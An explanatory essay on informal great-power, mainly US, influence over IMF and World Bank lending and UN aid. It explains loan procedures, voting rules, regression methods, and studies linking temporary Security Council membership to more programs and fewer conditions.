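# Informal great-power influence over international organizations: the statistical evidence and what it implies for an AI body

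## How international organizations decide, and what informal influence is

Informal influence over an international organization is the effect a member state has on the organization's decisions by means other than its votes and the other powers the written rules give it. Economists and political scientists have looked for it mainly in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, both based in Washington, because these lenders keep long records of which country received money, when, how much and on what terms. In most of this research the leading state, meaning the organization's most powerful member, is the United States.

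The United States and European governments led the creation of the IMF and the World Bank at the end of the Second World War. The IMF monitors its members' economic policies, advises them, and lends to governments that cannot get enough foreign currency to pay for imports and service their debts. According to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), it has 191 members and about 3,100 employees, and in November 2025 it had 21 active programs worth $115 billion. The World Bank finances economic development in low- and middle-income countries. Much of its money pays for specific projects, such as roads or water systems, which the IMF does not fund.

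### How the IMF makes a loan

An IMF loan begins when a government asks for one. The IMF's economists for that country write an internal policy note proposing a position, other departments review it, and management (the managing director and the deputies) clears it. IMF staff guidance (2025) caps the note at 3,600 words for a new program.

A staff mission then negotiates with the government. In June 2023, for example, an IMF team reached a "staff-level agreement" with Pakistan on a nine-month loan of about $3 billion. The deal still needed approval from the executive board, the standing body of directors who represent the member states (IMF 2023).

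Most of the bargaining concerns conditions, the policy changes that the borrower promises in return for the money. The IMF distinguishes four kinds:

- Prior actions are steps the government must take before the board approves the loan or completes a review.
- Quantitative performance criteria are measurable limits, such as a ceiling on government borrowing from the central bank.
- Indicative targets are also numerical, but staff use them more loosely, often where forecasts are too uncertain for a firm limit.
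- Structural benchmarks are reforms that often cannot be reduced to a number, such as a restructuring plan for the banks.

El Salvador's 2025 loan illustrates how wide-ranging the promises can be. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Extended Fund Facility*, the government promised to improve its budget balance before interest payments by about 3.5 percent of national income over three years, raise the liquid reserves that banks must hold, make accepting Bitcoin voluntary for private businesses, and collect taxes only in US dollars.

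The borrower puts its commitments into a letter of intent. Under the IMF's *Guidelines on Conditionality*, the country's authorities write this letter with help from IMF staff, and in exceptional cases they may add a confidential side letter, which the board also sees. The managing director then recommends the program to the board. The 25 directors usually meet several times a week, chaired by the managing director, and work largely from papers that IMF management and staff have prepared. If they agree, the loan becomes an "arrangement", which is a board decision, not a treaty, and assures the country of money up to a set amount over a set period.

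The country gets that money in instalments. El Salvador could draw about $113 million on approval, roughly 8 percent of the $1.4 billion it was due over 40 months. The board normally reviews each program every six months and releases further instalments if it judges the program to be on track. A government that misses a performance criterion needs a waiver, which the board may grant if it believes the program will still succeed, perhaps because the miss was small or the government has already corrected it. Missed benchmarks and indicative targets need no waiver, but the board considers them when it judges the program as a whole.

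Nearly all of these steps involve discretion. Staff choose how many conditions to ask for, management decides what to recommend, and directors decide whether a missed target was minor. Under the guidelines, the IMF must treat its members uniformly but also consider each borrower's circumstances, administrative capacity and domestic politics. Two countries in similar trouble can therefore receive different terms for good reasons, and a political favor to one of them would look much the same in the documents.

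World Bank lending follows a similar path, organized around projects. The government and Bank staff choose and prepare a project, staff appraise it, the two sides negotiate terms, the Bank's executive board approves the loan, and the Bank pays out as the work proceeds.

### Votes, vetoes and customary posts

Neither lender gives its members equal votes. Each IMF member gets a small equal allotment of votes plus a much larger number tied to its quota, a financial commitment that broadly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has the largest share of votes, 16.49 percent. Major policy decisions require 85 percent of all votes, so the United States is the only country that can block them alone.

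The US veto can delay an IMF decision even if the US never votes against it. In 2023 the IMF's Board of Governors, its highest body, approved an increase in quotas that cannot take effect without US participation, which requires an act of Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking that act in October 2026, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the increase would leave the US voting share, and so the veto, unchanged.

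Individual loans need only a simple majority, so the United States can neither push a loan through nor stop one without partners who hold about another third of the votes. Members have elected all the directors since November 2016, according to the IMF's *Governance Structure*; before then, the five members with the largest quotas appointed theirs. Some large members, including the United States, still have their own director, while most countries share one. The directors usually decide by consensus, without a formal vote.

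The US share of votes at the World Bank differs between the Bank's lending arms. The World Bank's *United States*, a page of voting data, puts it at 16.05 percent in April 2026 for the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which lends mainly to middle-income countries at market-based rates. In the International Development Association, which serves the poorest countries on much easier terms, the share was 9.56 percent in December 2025. The United States can also veto changes to the IBRD's founding charter.

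By custom, the IMF's managing director has always been a European, and the United States picks the World Bank's president. Americans have also by custom held the IMF's second post, first deputy managing director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The most recent appointee, Daniel Katz, had been Bessent's chief of staff (GZERO Media, *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*). In April 2026 the members endorsed wording that calls for an open and merit-based choice of managing director, but Ekeghe (2026) reports in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process* that the wording does not itself end Europe's hold on the job. None of these customs is in the founding articles, so any influence a government gains through them is informal as defined above.

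### The UN Security Council

Many studies of lending depend on who sits on a third body, the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorize the use of force. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten, called temporary members, for two-year terms. It elects five each year, with seats reserved for each region of the world, and a country that has just finished a term cannot stand again immediately.

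A Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favor. Any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, except on procedural matters, but an abstention does not block it. So even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten temporary members. Each temporary member has one vote, whatever its size or wealth, so during its two-year term a poor country can have a vote that a great power wants. The great power may be able to act without a resolution, but political scientist Randall Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* that the United States finds force cheaper and more effective when it acts alongside an international organization.

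### Informal influence and its three look-alikes

Powerful states often get what they want from international organizations, but this alone does not establish informal influence. They may have won by voting, other members may have wanted the same thing, or the organization's staff may have reached the same view on their own.

A hypothetical country, Verania, asks the IMF for a $2 billion loan. The IMF mission's first draft requires the government to abolish fuel subsidies before it receives any money. The program that the board approves requires only a plan to reduce the subsidies within two years. US officials had wanted this leniency. It could have come about in four ways.

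In one case, directors with 55 percent of the votes, including the US director, refuse to approve the draft until staff soften it. Without the US share of 16.49 percent, the objectors would have 38.51 percent and would lose. The United States has made the difference, but through formal voting power, which the rules give it.

Now suppose that gas for Japan and much of Europe crosses Verania in a pipeline, and that their governments fear riots if fuel prices jump. They press for leniency and would have done so whatever the United States thought. US officials share their interest in leniency and are pleased with the outcome, but they did not cause it.

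Alternatively, the mission's economists conclude that a sudden price rise would wreck the banking reform they care about most, and they rewrite the condition without hearing from any government. They would have recommended the same delay even if the United States had demanded immediate abolition. Here the staff and a powerful state hold the same views.

Informal influence is the influence a state has apart from its formal powers, such as its vote. In a hypothetical case, an IMF mission sets a loan condition for Verania, which hosts an American air base. Before the paper goes to the board, a US Treasury official telephones IMF management, management tells the mission to relax the condition, and the directors approve the program by consensus. The original condition would have stood if the United States had been indifferent, but no American vote was needed to change it.

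Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. Votes still matter under consensus, because the chair who sums up a discussion has to consider whether the proposal would win if the directors voted, as the IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* explains. Some influence that looks informal may therefore come from formal voting power, even when no vote is held. Staff opinion is also hard to separate from state influence. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, observes that the IMF selects its staff in ways that lead them to pursue aims its major shareholders share, such as prudent budgets and open trade, so those shareholders have little need to supervise daily work. If a leading state helped to shape that selection, some of the staff's apparently independent agreement with it results from influence it exercised years earlier.

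A US Treasury statement shows why informal influence is hard to establish. In a 2025 report to Congress, quoted in Transparency International U.S.'s *U.S. To IMF* (2026), the Treasury wrote that IMF programs promote market-oriented reforms "as a result of" the US director's office engaging with IMF staff. Read literally, this is a claim of influence over staff, outside any vote. But the Treasury was reporting to the legislature that oversees it and had a strong incentive to claim credit. IMF economists and most of the other large shareholders have also long favored market-oriented reform, so the programs might have looked the same if the US office had not engaged with staff.

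### The puzzle

If great powers do influence international organizations informally, it is hard to see how. A country with about a sixth of the votes can stop the IMF from changing its basic rules, but this gives it no direct control over whether Pakistan gets a loan or how many conditions come with it. Yet the Congressional Research Service, summarizing several studies, reports that US allies tend to get more favorable programs than other countries.

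It is equally hard to see why the other members would accept this, since membership is voluntary. Stone argues that two popular criticisms of international organizations cannot both be right. Some critics say that the organizations have escaped their members' control, but then governments should refuse to give them so much authority. Others say that they merely serve powerful states, but then weaker states should see no point in taking part. In Stone's theory of informal governance, unwritten rules let the leading state override ordinary procedures in exceptional cases.

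Dissatisfied members also have alternatives. China accounted for 17.7 percent of world output in 2024, and its voting share at the IMF and the World Bank falls further short of its economic weight than any other member's does. In 2016 it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes and the United States is not a member. It has still remained in the IMF and the World Bank and sought a larger vote in both.

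## How researchers measure influence that leaves no record

If a US official calls IMF management about Verania, the hypothetical borrower with the American air base, researchers will probably never see a record of the call, so they look for its effects in the lending data. If such calls are common, countries that matter to the United States should on average get larger loans or fewer conditions than other countries in similar economic trouble.

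### The standard regression

Most studies start from a large table in which each row is one country in one year. They then run a regression, a calculation that finds how much an outcome changes with each of several other quantities while the rest stay fixed. The usual equation is:

yᵢₜ = β · Closenessᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γ · Needᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

A country's loan in a given year depends on its political closeness to a powerful state, its economic need, its usual level of borrowing, general conditions that year, and everything else.

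- yᵢₜ is the outcome for country i in year t, such as the size of a new loan.
- β is the number the researcher wants. It is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit rise in closeness.
- γ does the same for economic need. In practice "need" is several variables, such as national income and foreign reserves, each with its own coefficient.
- αᵢ is the country fixed effect, one number per country. It absorbs everything about the country that does not change, such as its location, so that β rests on comparing each country with itself over time.
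- δₜ is the year fixed effect, one number per year. It absorbs whatever hit all countries alike, such as a global recession.
- εᵢₜ is the error, the part of the outcome that the other terms do not explain.

The subscript t−1 means closeness and need are the previous year's values, so this year's loan is less likely to have caused them.

Suppose Verania borrowed $200 million in 2010 and $312 million in 2014, and its closeness to the United States rose by one unit in between. Kaldoria, another invented country, borrowed $500 million and then $600 million, and its closeness did not change. Economic need stayed the same in both countries. Kaldoria borrowed more than Verania in both years, but the country effects remove that difference and leave only the changes. Kaldoria's loans grew by 20 percent, which the regression treats as the general trend. With the same growth, Verania would have borrowed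 $240 million in 2014. It borrowed 30 percent more than that, and the regression attributes the excess to closeness.

Researchers usually put the natural logarithm of the loan into the equation so that percentage changes can be added and subtracted. Verania's logged loan rose by 0.445 and Kaldoria's by 0.182, so β, the difference, is about 0.26. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient converts it back into a percentage change. Here e^0.26 is 1.297, an increase of about 30 percent. Small coefficients are close to the percentage change, since a coefficient of 0.05 means 5.1 percent, but a coefficient of 0.69 means a doubling.

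The need term matters just as much. If Verania's reserves had also fallen by an amount that usually goes with 10 percent larger loans, the expected loan would be $264 million, the excess only 18 percent, and β about 0.17. A study that left out reserves would attribute to politics some lending that the economic situation explains.

Real studies fit the equation to hundreds or thousands of rows and report a standard error, which indicates how far β might be off by chance. With a coefficient of 0.26 and a standard error of 0.10, the usual 95 percent range runs from about 0.06 to 0.46, which corresponds to an effect of 7 to 58 percent. Researchers call a result statistically significant when this range excludes zero.

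*Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021) uses a typical version of this design. It measures whether a country started a new program, how large the program was, and how many conditions it carried, with heavier conditions counting for more. For the yes-or-no outcome, β is a change in probability, so 0.05 means five percentage points. The paper includes country effects but no year effects, and it controls for the IMF's liquidity ratio, which measures how much money the IMF has available to lend.

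Country fixed effects hide influence that stays constant over time. If the air base was there throughout, and the United States won Verania easier terms every time, α absorbs the favor and β doesn't capture it. Averages also hide rare events. If a powerful state intervened in one program out of twenty and doubled the loan each time, the average effect on the logged loan would be about 0.035, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in most studies.

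### Measures of closeness

Researchers cannot observe how much the US government cares about a country, so they need a stand-in. They have favored voting in the UN General Assembly, because almost every country votes there every year on the same resolutions as the United States.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of votes on which two countries voted the same way. Its main weakness is that it depends on what the Assembly votes on. Suppose the Assembly holds 80 votes in one year. Verania sides with the United States on half of the 60 economic votes and opposes it on all 20 votes about a regional war, so agreement is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent. The next year the war ends and the 20 resolutions disappear. Verania votes as before on the other 60, and agreement rises to 50 percent. A regression using this measure would show Verania moving sharply closer to the United States,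 although neither government changed its position.

Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. If two countries each vote yes on 80 percent of resolutions for unrelated reasons, they will agree 68 percent of the time. Häge and Hug, in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, recommend indices that correct for chance agreement. They also criticize the usual measures for ignoring resolutions that the Assembly adopts without a vote, which have made up between 50 and 90 percent of the total, depending on the year. They count each of these as a yes from every member. A government might stay silent under pressure, but they reply that it might also vote yes under pressure. When they reran a well-known study of foreign aid by Alesina and Dollar with both corrections, voting similarity lost most of its power to explain who received aid.

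Ideal points deal with the agenda problem more directly. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten 2017) estimates an ideal point for every country in each year from 1946 to 2012. This is the country's place on a single line that represents positions toward the US-led liberal order. In the model, each resolution splits the line into countries likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no. Nearly identical resolutions come up year after year, and the model assumes that they always split the line at the same places, which makes countries' positions comparable over time. If Verania changes its vote on a repeated resolution, its estimated position moves, but 20 extra votes about a war should barely move it. Verania's closeness to the United States is then the distance between their positions.

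The method assumes that the repeated resolutions mean the same thing each year and that a single line can describe world politics. Häge and Hug consider both assumptions very strong. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (2018), Bailey and Voeten themselves found a second division, between richer and poorer countries, that mattered from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. A single ideal point misses this division, and many lending studies cover those years.

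Better estimates of countries' UN positions still measure agreement with the United States, not importance to it. US officials may care far more about Egypt or Pakistan, even if they vote against Washington, than about a small island state that always votes with it. Assembly resolutions are also not binding, so a vote has few consequences and shows little about how strongly a government feels. Researchers have therefore tried other measures, each with a weakness.

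| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US aid | Countries to which the US government chooses to give money | Often rises in the same crises that send countries to the IMF |
| Trade with the United States | US commercial interests | Grows with the borrower's economy and misses military importance |
| Exposure of US banks | What US banks would lose if the country defaulted | Tends to be high in heavily indebted countries, which may need larger loans anyway |
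| Alliance with the United States | A formal security commitment | Rarely changes, so country fixed effects absorb most of it |
| Shared treaties and memberships | Long-term commitments that both governments have made | Changes slowly, and treaty choices largely follow trade |

These measures are not interchangeable. Copelovitch and Powers report a correlation of only about 0.19 (1 would be a perfect correlation) between countries' distance from the United States in UN votes and their distance in treaty commitments. In their reanalysis, the apparent advantage of countries close to the United States sometimes disappears or reverses when they switch measures. A result that holds for only one measure of closeness is therefore weak evidence of influence.

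### Other explanations for a correlation

Even a perfect measure of closeness would leave several ways to misread β.

Lending may affect closeness to the United States. A government that wants an IMF program may start voting with Washington in the hope of getting one, and a government that depends on US aid may do so for fear of losing it. Poor states' positions also seem more flexible to begin with. *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?* finds that states with limited financial capacity change their votes on repeated resolutions more readily. Using closeness from the year before the loan removes only part of this problem, since a finance ministry can see a crisis coming more than a year ahead.

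A third factor may drive both a country's closeness to the United States and its IMF lending. Suppose that Verania elects a reformist government that wants closer ties with the West and also cuts the budget deficit. It votes with the United States more often, and the IMF lends it more because the staff like its policies. The regression would show a link between closeness and lending even if no US official intervened. Country and year fixed effects would not remove this link, because the change of government happened in only one country and partway through the period.

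Countries also choose whether to borrow, which can bias estimates of American influence. Copelovitch and Powers have 5,738 country-years in which a program might have begun, but they can study program size in only 741, because the rest have no new program. If friends of the United States expect easy terms, they may go to the IMF early, while their problems are mild, and need fewer conditions for purely economic reasons. The bias could also run the other way. Friends may get emergency money from Washington first and turn to the IMF only when that fails, so their programs look harsh even though the United States has helped them throughout.

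The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a country borrows but has no other connection to the outcome. Copelovitch and Powers multiply the IMF's liquidity by each country's past tendency to borrow. When the IMF has plenty of money, habitual borrowers get more new programs than countries that rarely borrow, regardless of their politics. The method fails if IMF liquidity is linked to habitual borrowers' loan terms in some other way, for example because global economic conditions affect them differently. The correction did not change their main findings.

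The published record may be lopsided because journals and authors tend to prefer significant results and researchers can choose among many specifications. Three outcomes and five measures of closeness make 15 possible tests. If politics had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 54 percent. Published effects also tend to be too large, because small samples produce significant results only when the estimate is large. With a standard error of 0.13, an estimate has to exceed about 0.25 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.10, every significant positive estimate is at least two and a half times the true effect. Copelovitch and Powers note a related habit in the IMF literature, where authors often mention results for shareholders other than the United States only in footnotes.

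### A two-year seat as a test

Ideally, researchers would make some countries important to the United States at random and track what happened to their loans. Temporary membership of the UN Security Council comes nearer to this experiment than any measure of a country's closeness to the United States. Researchers replace closeness in the equation with a variable that equals 1 while a country holds a seat and 0 otherwise, and can then follow many countries as they join and leave the Council. For example, *Global horse trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) applies this method to IMF programs, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004.

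The main advantage is that a temporary member must leave after two years, whatever its economy, government or friendships are like at the time, because immediate re-election is banned. A reformist government may help a country win a seat, but fading enthusiasm for reform does not explain why the seat ends.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker 2006) gives three reasons why a country might receive more aid when it is on the council: a powerful state is buying its vote, the seat draws attention to its needs, or it is becoming more prominent and gaining both seats and money as a result. Each would produce a different pattern over time. Vote buying should raise aid when the country is elected and end soon after it leaves. Aid prompted by attention to a poor country's needs should fade slowly, if at all. Growing prominence should raise aid gradually, starting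 before the election and continuing after the term.

The importance of a vote also varies. Some members serve while the Council is debating a war, others in quiet years, and no country can know at its election which it will get. Vote buying should therefore be most visible in eventful years, a pattern the other two explanations give little reason to expect. Kuziemko and Werker found that US aid fitted the vote-buying explanation both in its timing and in how it varied with the importance of votes.

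Countries campaign for Council seats and other countries vote on them, so some writers go too far in treating membership as if it were assigned from outside, as *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025) does when it refers to the "exogenous variation" of Council seats. *The Determinants of Election to the United Nations Security Council* (Dreher, Gould and colleagues, 2014) studied 180 elections between 1970 and 2005. In about 80 percent of them, the regional group had already settled on a candidate and the General Assembly confirmed it. Turn-taking was the only factor that mattered in every region and period. The longer a country had waited, the better its chances. But populous countries did better in every region except Eastern Europe, and richer ones did better in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries at war did worse in Africa and Latin America after the Cold War.

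A country's turn in the regional rotation for a Security Council seat is not guaranteed. African states nominated Guinea-Bissau for the 1993 election, but it won only 82 votes in the first round, well short of the required two-thirds. Nigeria then entered the race and won the seat.

Fixed effects and controls can account for population, income and war. The study also found that US development aid did not predict election, so there is little sign that the United States gives seats to countries it already aids. In contested elections, however, countries that received US military aid were more likely to win, so a careful study should check whether its result depends on those cases.

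The test also measures only the value of a temporary vote, so it misses permanent favors to an ally. It does not isolate the money's effects on the recipient, because a seat can change a country's politics in other ways. Bashir and Lim (2013) make this point in *Misplaced Blame*, where they find that the data do not support a claim that aid given for votes harms the countries that receive it.

### Pressure, anticipation and shared views

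Suppose a study avoids all these problems and still finds a coefficient of 0.26. The number would be the same whether a Treasury official telephoned IMF management, the mission chief guessed what Washington would want and softened the program unprompted, or the mission's economists thought all along that countries with Verania's policies deserved larger loans. The first two are informal influence, because US wishes changed the program, and the third is not. A regression that uses only data on loans and closeness cannot distinguish these three explanations.

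A Council seat removes part of the ambiguity. IMF economists have no professional reason to think better of Verania's budget because it has joined the Council, so shared economic views cannot easily explain loans that grow when a country is elected and shrink when it leaves. IMF staff could still be anticipating what a great power wants, though, because they know which countries are on the Council.

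Researchers also struggle to tell which powerful state is responsible. The IMF's five largest shareholders in most of this period, the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, tend to be close to the same borrowers. In earlier work covering 1983 to 2003, Copelovitch found that these five countries' levels of UN voting agreement with borrowers had correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with one another. A loan that looks like a favor to a friend of the United States may equally be a favor to a friend of Japan, or a compromise that all five wanted.

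The most informative cases are those in which the large shareholders disagree. In 1989 Mexico asked the IMF to enlarge its loan by 40 percent so it could pay interest to commercial banks. The US government strongly supported the request, but Britain and Germany opposed it, and the IMF postponed the increase.

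## What countries receive while they sit on the Security Council

Researchers first used Council seats to study foreign aid, and later to study the IMF and the World Bank. Kuziemko and Werker compared each developing country's aid while it held a temporary seat with its aid in other years. They considered three explanations for why members might receive more aid. Only vote buying predicts that aid will jump around the election and fall back soon after the term ends.

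### Aid from the United States and the UN

Kuziemko and Werker used US government records to measure US aid from 1946 to 2001, combining economic and military aid and counting both loans and grants. They left out the permanent members and every country that the World Bank classed as high-income in 2003. This left 5,425 country-years, and the country held a Council seat in about 6 percent of them.

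In a simple comparison, Security Council members received about 4.6 times as much US aid as other countries. Kuziemko and Werker considered this implausibly high, because it also reflects which countries tend to win seats. After they added country and year fixed effects and separate trends for each region, the estimated increase fell to 59 percent. This estimate is still imprecise, with a coefficient of 0.466, a standard error of 0.239, and a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from no effect to an increase of about 154 percent.

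Between 1960 and 2001, countries received an estimated 8 percent more UN development aid on average while they sat on the Security Council. The estimate ranges from a 9 percent fall to a 28 percent rise and is not statistically different from zero.

The case for vote buying rests more on timing. The table below converts their coefficients into percentage differences from a country's usual aid.

| Year | US aid | UN aid |
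|---|---|---|
| Year before the election | −4% | 0% |
| Election year | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
| First year after the term | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after the term | +16% | +4% |

US aid follows the pattern we would expect if the US were buying votes. It averaged about 73 percent above its usual level in the election year and the two years of service, and about 5 percent above in the three years on either side. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. UN aid rises and falls about a year later, probably because the UN figures record money paid out, while the US figures record money committed. In the equivalent comparison, UN aid was 13 percent above its usual level against 2 percent, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in nine.

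Kuziemko and Werker also compared quiet years with eventful ones, dividing the years into three groups by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Whether a member's term falls in a quiet or eventful year is largely luck. Cameroon and Angola, for example, could not have known that they would be members when the United States sought support for invading Iraq in 2003.

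In the quietest years members received no extra US aid. In the busiest years their US aid rose by nearly 170 percent and their UN aid by 53 percent. Controlling for national income, which removed over a quarter of the data, lowered the US figure to about 110 percent. Leaving out 1990 and 1991 instead, the years of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the Gulf War, lowered it from nearly 170 percent to about 133 percent.

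The size of this effect depends heavily on how the paper treats countries that received nothing. The logarithm of zero does not exist, so the paper enters zero aid as $1. If Verania received no aid one year and $13,000 the next, the regression would record a rise of about 9.5 in logged aid, whereas a doubling from $10 million to $20 million adds only 0.69. Dropping all the years without aid shrinks the estimated increase in the busiest years from about 170 percent to 40 percent. The increase is still statistically significant, but the estimate for members in quiet years becomes about 41 percent less aid than usual, which vote buying does not obviously explain. Dropping those years also removes cases in which the United States started giving aid to a new member, so 40 percent may be too low.

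Kuziemko and Werker estimate the average gain at $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to $45 million and $8 million in important years. These amounts match the percentage effects applied to average aid. A few very large recipients raise that average, so most members probably gained less.

The Council has no control over the UN agencies that distribute aid, so Kuziemko and Werker looked at the five largest separately. Only UNICEF, the children's agency, gave members a statistically significant increase in aid, of 63 percent in important years. Every UNICEF director since 1947 had been American, and the agency consulted the US State Department on some policy actions. The UN Development Programme, which Americans ran until 2000, gave members a smaller increase that was not significant. The other three agencies showed no clear pattern.

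The paper concludes that the United States was probably using UNICEF, and possibly the Development Programme, as an instrument of foreign policy. But only one of its 15 comparisons (five agencies in three kinds of year) was significant at the 5 percent level, which could easily happen by chance. UNICEF gave the average country about $2 million a year, so an extra 63 percent is about $1.2 million, a small part of the $8 million increase in UN aid. The paper adds that governments earmark some of their contributions to UN agencies for specific projects, so the United States may have been directing only its own money.

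### More IMF programs, but not larger ones

The United States can give a country aid on its own, but an IMF program needs the approval of a board on which it has about a sixth of the votes. In *Global horse trading*, Dreher and colleagues recorded whether a country was in an IMF program at any point in the year for 7,146 country-years between 1951 and 2004.

Countries were in a program 28 percent of the time when off the Council and 34 percent when on it. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points among low- and middle-income countries. In the years just before and after a term, the rate was no different from that in other years off the Council.

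Country fixed effects reduced the difference from 6 points to 4.2, which was still significant. The effect remained with many different sets of control variables, including foreign reserves, debt payments and past IMF programs. However, a full set of controls cut the sample to about 1,100 country-years because much of the economic data is missing.

The effect is modest in absolute terms. Countries held temporary seats in about 465 of the country-years, so a 6-percentage-point difference amounts to about 28 extra country-years in a program over more than half a century.

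Some individual cases look more dramatic. Tanzania joined the Council for the first time in 1975 and Gabon in 1978, and each entered its first IMF program the same year. An IMF spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the oil crisis explained Tanzania's loans and called the evidence "anecdotal and circumstantial".

Across all the data, Dreher and colleagues found that Security Council membership had no effect on the size of IMF loans. They suggest that the IMF's own rules may limit how far its large shareholders can increase a loan for political reasons. A single case can give the wrong impression. Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million SDR (the IMF's unit of account) in 1981, when it was off the Council, and 300 million in 1983, when it was on it.

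### World Bank projects

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, found that temporary members of the Security Council received more World Bank projects, though the size of the loans did not change. The study covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and controlled for economic and political factors and for region, country and year. Its results resemble those for the IMF, although multilateral donors such as the World Bank are generally thought less open to strategic considerations than individual governments, according to *Trading Favors?* (2020).

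Both lenders therefore seem to give Council members more loans, but not larger ones. A study of loan size alone would have missed the effect.

### Fewer IMF conditions

Dreher and colleagues found early signs that Council members get lighter terms on IMF programs. In 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003, programs signed by Council members had 17 conditions on average, against 21 for other countries. The researchers called the result preliminary because few of the 38 countries had served on the Council.

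The IMF later gave Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland access to its own database of conditions. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2015, they used it to study up to 314 programs in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. The database counts each condition again every quarter, so they divided each program's total by the number of quarters it lasted. They also counted the year a country was elected to the Council as part of its membership, since the winner is often known in advance.

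Security Council members averaged 6.6 conditions on their IMF loans, compared with 8.3 for other countries. With controls that included US aid and the size of the loan, the estimated reduction was between two and a half and three conditions, or about 30 percent. The reported 95 percent range for one model is 2.7 to 3.1 fewer conditions, but this overstates how certain the result is, because in some other models the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level, which implies a much wider range.

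Members had to take fewer prior actions and meet fewer performance criteria, the conditions that most directly control whether money is paid. The evidence that they had fewer structural benchmarks was weaker. Members also faced fewer conditions on debt, the balance of payments, government credit and prices, but more on the public sector. One suggested explanation is that governments accept public-sector conditions more readily because a failure to comply is easier to hide.

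The number of conditions is a poor measure of how hard they are to meet. A government might prefer five easy reforms to one that would cause mass protests. For this reason, the study also measured how many of 20 policy areas each program covered. Members' programs covered 9.3 areas on average and other countries' covered 10.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Kenya is one of their examples. Its 1996–1999 IMF program averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 4.75, 3.75 and 5.25 in its 1993, 2000 and 2003 programs, when it was not on the Council. However, Kenya entered the program in March 1996 and won its seat that October. The light terms at the start could have been a reward for membership only if IMF officials or shareholders already expected Kenya to win.

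### Weaker results and failed tests

The most serious inconsistency is over whether members receive more in eventful years. Kuziemko and Werker found that extra aid was concentrated in years when the Council was in the news, but Dreher and colleagues applied the same measure to IMF programs and found no significant difference. They also found no significant sign that dictatorships or countries politically closer to the United States benefited more from a seat, although both might be easier to win over.

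US aid was highest in the second year of the term, but for IMF programs, only the first year had a significant effect when each year was tested separately with controls. These programs usually last more than a year, so one granted as a favor in the first year would often still be running in the second.

The effect on IMF programs also varies by region and period. It appears in Africa, in Asia and the Pacific, and in Latin America and the Caribbean. It is weak in Eastern Europe and absent in the Middle East and North Africa. The authors argue that votes there are costly to buy because Council business so often involves Israel, and that IMF loans matter little to countries with oil and large reserves. Both explanations are plausible, but the authors offered them after seeing the result.

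During the Cold War, the effect held only for countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. This fits vote buying, because NATO members would have voted with the United States anyway and Warsaw Pact members would have refused. After the Cold War, the effect on programs was still positive but significant only at the 10 percent level. That period is shorter, so its estimates should be noisier. The conditions study, which covers only programs from 1992 onward, found a clearer effect, so lenient terms may have outlasted easier access to loans.

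In that study, the reduction in conditions held up for the IMF's low-interest programs for the poorest countries. For its standard programs, which mostly serve middle-income countries, the effect was significant only in the simplest model with the largest sample. It was no longer significant when the authors kept only the programs with data on all the control variables, even before they added those controls. They could not tell whether the missing data or the missing controls explained the difference.

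Fumiko Tamura and Takuma Kunieda extended an early version of Kuziemko and Werker's paper and reached the same conclusions with different specifications. Bashir and Lim, however, pointed out that some council members whose economies did badly had received no obvious increase in aid.

### Whether the winners were already different

The Council test would be misleading if something that helps a country win a seat also brings it money. Dreher, Gould and colleagues found that elections to the Council are not random, but that US development aid did not predict who won.

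For IMF loans, the main worry is that a country's economic troubles might affect its chances of election. In *Global horse trading*, Dreher and colleagues found no sign of this. Debt payments, reserves, inflation, growth, past IMF programs and new World Bank projects did not predict who served, but a country's past terms, its share of UN funding and the number of peacekeepers it supplied did. Using those three predictors as instrumental variables, they found no evidence that their original estimates were biased, though the instrumental estimate was no longer significant with the full set of controls.

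More recent work suggests that giving aid can also help a country win a seat. Uzonyi (2025), in *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council*, found that governments that gave more aid between 1960 and 2022 were more likely to be elected, after controlling for income, population, democracy and the years since their last term. He argues that aid makes a donor look like a responsible member of the UN and earns it votes from the governments it helps.

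Turkey's campaign for a seat in 2008 is his main example. Its government raised foreign aid rapidly from 2003 and won 151 of 192 votes. Officials from Iceland, which lost in the same election, recalled that several governments had told them exactly what Turkey had given and asked whether Iceland could match it.

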